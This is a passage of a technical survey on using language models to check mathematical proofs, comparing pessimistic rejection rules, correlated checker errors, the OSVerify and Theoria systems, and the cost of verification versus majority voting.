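Rejecting a proof if any of eight runs flags an error catches nearly every flawed proof but also rejects a third of the sound ones. A majority vote over nine such runs would almost never reject a sound proof, but it would catch only about 10% of the flawed ones, fewer than a single run catches.

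In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) test three versions of the rule:

- The simple version reads the whole proof n times.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check focused on each chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds it needs at most seven checks.

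Reading each of 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs once, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and caught about 66% of the flawed ones, a figure inferred from its overall score. Three progressive rounds caught 81.6% of the flawed proofs but accepted only 85.0% of the correct ones. Majority voting barely changed the results.

Some of the extra false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections to proofs labelled correct:

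| Checker | Critical error found | Minor error found | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The pessimistic rule therefore looks much safer with a strong checker than with a weak one. But the samples are small. The researchers also looked for bad labels only among proofs that were labelled correct but that the checkers had rejected, so their corrections could only improve the checkers' scores.

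Pooling objections also works for individual steps. Wang and colleagues had three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b look for errors in Hard2Verify's solutions, then discuss them. The joint verdict scored 82.3, against about 69 for the best single run, almost entirely because it caught more errors. Precision changed little. When they instead flagged only the steps that a majority of a panel had flagged, recall fell to between 38% and 63%, depending on the panel. Keeping every objection gave most of the benefit of discussion.

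### Why repeated runs are not independent

Runs of the same model share its training, its prompt and the proof, and differ only in random sampling, so they can make the same mistake. A model that has learned L'Hôpital's rule without its last condition may accept step 3 of the limit solution every time. False alarms can repeat too. If the model always objects to an odd passage found in 5% of sound proofs, and never objects to the other sound proofs, the false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many times it checks each proof.

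Huang and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate rose from 8.3% to 15.0%, much less than it would have if the checks were independent. Seven independent checks, each with an 8.3% false-alarm rate, would reject 45% of correct proofs. The comparison is rough, because checking a quarter of a proof may raise fewer false alarms than checking all of it.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for a system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by supervised fine-tuning, each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The researchers later compared this rule with others on 300 proofs, using a jury of three outside models to decide which proofs were correct.

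| Rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 runs, reinforcement learning version | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| All 8 runs, fine-tuned version | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| All 16 runs | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The 300 proofs include an unusual number of difficult ones, so the rates would probably be different on ordinary proofs.

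Two flawed proofs each passed all 16 judgements and eight more by a third version of the model. One had only a small slip. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. If each run had an independent 20% chance of detecting that error, all 24 would miss it only about 0.5% of the time, so these models probably had almost no chance of detecting it. The jury seems to miss some of the same errors as the Nemotron judges. Both gave the system a competition total of about 32 points, against the official 30, and the whole difference came from two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

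Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with average correlation r, the estimate is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that only to 2.6. The figures may be different for mathematical proofs.

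A checker's errors can also be correlated across solutions to the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports this pattern but can't establish whether the checker has a blind spot or some problems are harder to check.

Rejecting 81% of correct proofs suited the NVIDIA system because accepting a flawed proof ended the search for a better one. A rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or submit it as a last resort. Someone with only one proof to check would want a very different rule.

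### OSVerify: proposing errors and judging them separately

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from a limit on false alarms. They want a checker that rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than, say, 5% of valid ones. Their system, OSVerify, has one stage that looks for possible errors and another that decides whether each is serious:

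1. **Splitting.** A model divides the solution in two, then divides each half again unless it is already a single simple argument. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole solution.
2. **Proposing.** For each piece, the model reads the problem and the full solution, then lists possible errors in that piece. It has to identify the claim, explain what is wrong with it and say how this affects the result.
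3. **Validating.** A separate call receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times for each proposed error.
4. **Deciding.** An error's score is the share of the 16 calls that label it substantial. The solution's score is the highest score of any error, and the system rejects the solution if this reaches a chosen threshold.

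Under the pessimistic rule, one baseless objection is enough to reject a sound proof. In OSVerify, an objection must survive repeated checks, much as objections in Theoria must pass a pedantry filter.

For the limit solution, the instructions would probably lead to labels like these:

| Proposed error | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x² sin(1/x) has no derivative near 0 | Not real | It has one at every x ≠ 0 |
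| The solution never shows that cos x is nonzero near 0 | Minor | A reader can supply this at once |
| Step 3 uses L'Hôpital's rule, but the quotient of derivatives has no limit | Substantial | The conclusion depends on it and is false |

Benchmarks differ on which flaws count as substantial. For olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is substantial. For research proofs, the validator accepts expert sketches, so an unproved step can be minor even if it would be hard to prove, but applying a theorem where it doesn't hold is still substantial. An unproved side condition could therefore lead to rejection under the olympiad policy but not the research policy.

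#### Data and results

Nie and colleagues used three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to Putnam problems. Their version of Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid solutions, after they found errors in five that the benchmark labels valid. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to First Proof's first 20 problems. They used fairly weak checkers, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve.

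One test of whether judging one error is easier than judging a whole solution compared AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad items rejected against the share of good items rejected as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three flawed proofs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two sound ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the flawed proof scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

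On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single proposed errors. This supports the idea behind OSVerify, but it doesn't mean that the system separates valid from invalid proofs with an AUROC of 0.90. People labelled the solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors. The second test also leaves out any error that wasn't proposed, and some proposals may be easy to dismiss because they are obviously wrong.

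The results for complete solutions are better evidence. This table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones:

| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-solution judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16 judgements, reject if any objects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 16 judgements, best threshold | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
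| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the method rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every solution. The pessimistic rule almost always gets a zero with gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-5 mini it also gets a zero on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, but on Hard2Verify it rejected 82.9% of invalid solutions without rejecting any valid ones. The rule's false-alarm rate evidently depends a good deal on the model and the proofs.

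Increasing the number of whole-solution judgements from 16 to 64 barely changed the best-threshold result on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, repeated judging rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, while OSVerify rejected 86.2%.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test solutions, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic. When they set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions instead, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Repeated judging rejected no solutions, valid or invalid. Putnam100's valid solutions are also all official ones, while its invalid solutions come from models, so a checker could do well partly by recognising the style. FirstProof-Eval mixes human and model solutions, so its smaller gain is probably more reliable.

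Another checker can also supply the proposed errors. When Pseudo-Formalization's block checks proposed them, OSVerify's validator rejected 94.4% of invalid Hard2Verify solutions under the 5% limit, compared with 89.6% for voting on the block checker's verdicts.

#### Use on research papers

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), one of OSVerify's developers, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. The draft had passed 12 rounds of checks by other AI systems, but OSVerify found an error in it and suggested repairs. Liu estimates that checking a paper takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a subscription's weekly quota.

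In these cases, the method found errors that other AI checks had missed. The cases don't establish its false-alarm rate on research papers, because neither account includes the number of objections that experts dismissed.

### Certifying or declining answers with open-weight models

Theoria certifies an answer only if its judges accept every change between steps. Gupta and colleagues ran it on models that anyone can download. Their strongest configuration used Qwen3-14B for most roles and gpt-oss-20b to rewrite solutions as states. They ran it three times on 100 GPQA science questions, the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 100 problems from MATH-500.

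| Questions | First answers matching the key | Attempts certified | Certified answers matching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

The third column is the method's coverage and the last is its precision. None of the percentages in the table measures whether the reasoning was sound. On GPQA and AIME, certified answers were more likely to be right, but the method left most attempts without an answer. On MATH-500 there was little room for improvement. The AIME precision is based on only 19 certified answers, with a 95% interval from 78% to 100%.

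#### Comparison with voting

A system that uses majority voting can also decline to answer. It asks the solver the same question several times and keeps the answer only if the attempts agree. Theoria used about as many tokens per GPQA question as eight attempts by the solver. When Gupta and colleagues kept only the answers on which all eight attempts agreed, they kept 35 of 100, the same coverage as Theoria, and 29 of those were right (82.9%).

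Theoria's 87.6% is 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be usefully better. The two methods were matched on output, but Theoria also read 72,000 tokens per question, compared with about 6,400 for eight attempts. With 30 attempts, voting used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as Theoria. If attempts that gave no answer didn't count as disagreement, it kept 41 answers, of which 38 (92.7%) were right.

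#### Answers that never reached a judge

An answer is often declined before any judge reads it, though the result looks the same as when a judge finds an error. Gupta and colleagues traced a separate run of 100 questions that used Qwen3-14B throughout. In 52 of the 88 that ran to completion, the model never produced a valid list of states, so there was nothing to judge. In another 15, the rewriting model rejected the solution before it reached a judge. A common mistake was to put the label of a fact where the answer belonged.

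The result comes from a weak configuration and doesn't give the failure rate of the stronger one. Of the stronger configuration's 90 attempts on AIME, 69 ended in a software error, usually because a model got stuck, and only two ended in a recorded decline. The high precision on AIME may therefore partly reflect which problems the software could finish.

#### What outside auditors accepted

Gupta and colleagues then had stronger models audit the 105 certified GPQA solutions without seeing the answer key. A GPT model read all 105, and a Claude model read 57 before the audit was interrupted. They accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the solutions, depending on how one combines their verdicts. The GPT model rejected 25 solutions whose answers matched the key.

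This gap suggests that many correct answers had faulty or incomplete support. The exact number is unknown because nobody checked the solutions by hand or with a proof assistant. The auditors also saw only part of each state, so some of what they reported missing may be present in the full solution.

The two auditors gave the same verdict on 46 of the 57 solutions that both read (81%). Since each accepted roughly two thirds, they would agree on about 55% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

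κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0.57 for the stronger auditors, which is moderate agreement. For two pairs of open-weight auditors, it was 0.04 and −0.01. Those models accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the solutions, and two auditors who each accept 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Their verdicts often matched, but a rejection by one barely helped predict the other's verdict. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are this rare. It measures consistency, not accuracy, so even 0.57 doesn't show that the stronger auditors were right.

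#### Why the judges rejected steps

Across the whole study, the judges' 1,878 rejections contained 4,547 labelled issues:

| Label | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 44.4% |
| Misapplied theorem | 24.6% |
| Fabricated citation | 14.9% |
| Arithmetic error | 11.2% |
| Circular reasoning | 0.7% |
| Other or cosmetic | 4.2% |

Misapplied theorems make up a quarter of these complaints, but their share of real errors may be different, because models assigned the labels and some of the objections must be false alarms. Theoria's format also requires every premise to appear in the list, which probably leads to more complaints about hidden premises.

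### When checking steps repays its cost

If a question has a short answer and the user wants only that, it usually makes sense to try voting first. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with written checks of each solution at equal computation. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems, checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The models are old, but checking every solution many times still uses computation that could have produced more solutions. The hardest problems benefited most from checking, probably because most attempts at them are wrong and a vote then picks a wrong answer.

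Voting doesn't work for proofs, which have no short answer to compare, and it can't show whether a right answer came from a valid derivation. The cheaper alternative in these cases is a judge that reads the whole proof, and adding other models to a strong judge improves it little. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and a panel of GPT-5.4 and four other models scored 84.4. Several checks by a cheap model can be better value than one by an expensive model. In the same tests, a panel of three gpt-oss-120b runs cost $12.35 for 200 solutions and scored 82.3, while one reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

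The case for detailed checking is strongest when an expert will read whatever the checker accepts. Nie and colleagues calculate how many solutions the expert has to read for each valid one. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of invalid ones rejected and F the share of valid ones rejected, the number is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F)).

Suppose 5% of solutions are valid and the checker rejects 5% of those. Based on the Hard2Verify results for gpt-oss-120b, an expert would have to read about 7.2 solutions for each valid one after repeated whole-solution judging, and about 4.1 after OSVerify. Experts took 90 minutes on average to grade one of these solutions, so OSVerify would save more than four and a half hours of work per valid solution. It would use about 4 million tokens to do so, which costs less than $3 at the prices Wang and colleagues paid. If only one solution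 in a thousand is valid, the expert would still have to read about 160 for each valid one after OSVerify, so a better solver would probably help more than a better checker.

It also makes sense to reserve detailed checks for proofs that pass a quick one. Huang and colleagues used their checkers to guide Gemini 3 Pro as it revised its solutions to the 2025 olympiad. Reading each whole proof 12 times led to a score of 17 out of 42 and used 1.31 million tokens. Progressive checking, which rejects proofs with obvious errors at the first reading and checks only the rest step by step, led to a score of 22 and used 0.99 million tokens. Most of the difference in score comes from a single problem, so the reduction in tokens is the more convincing result.
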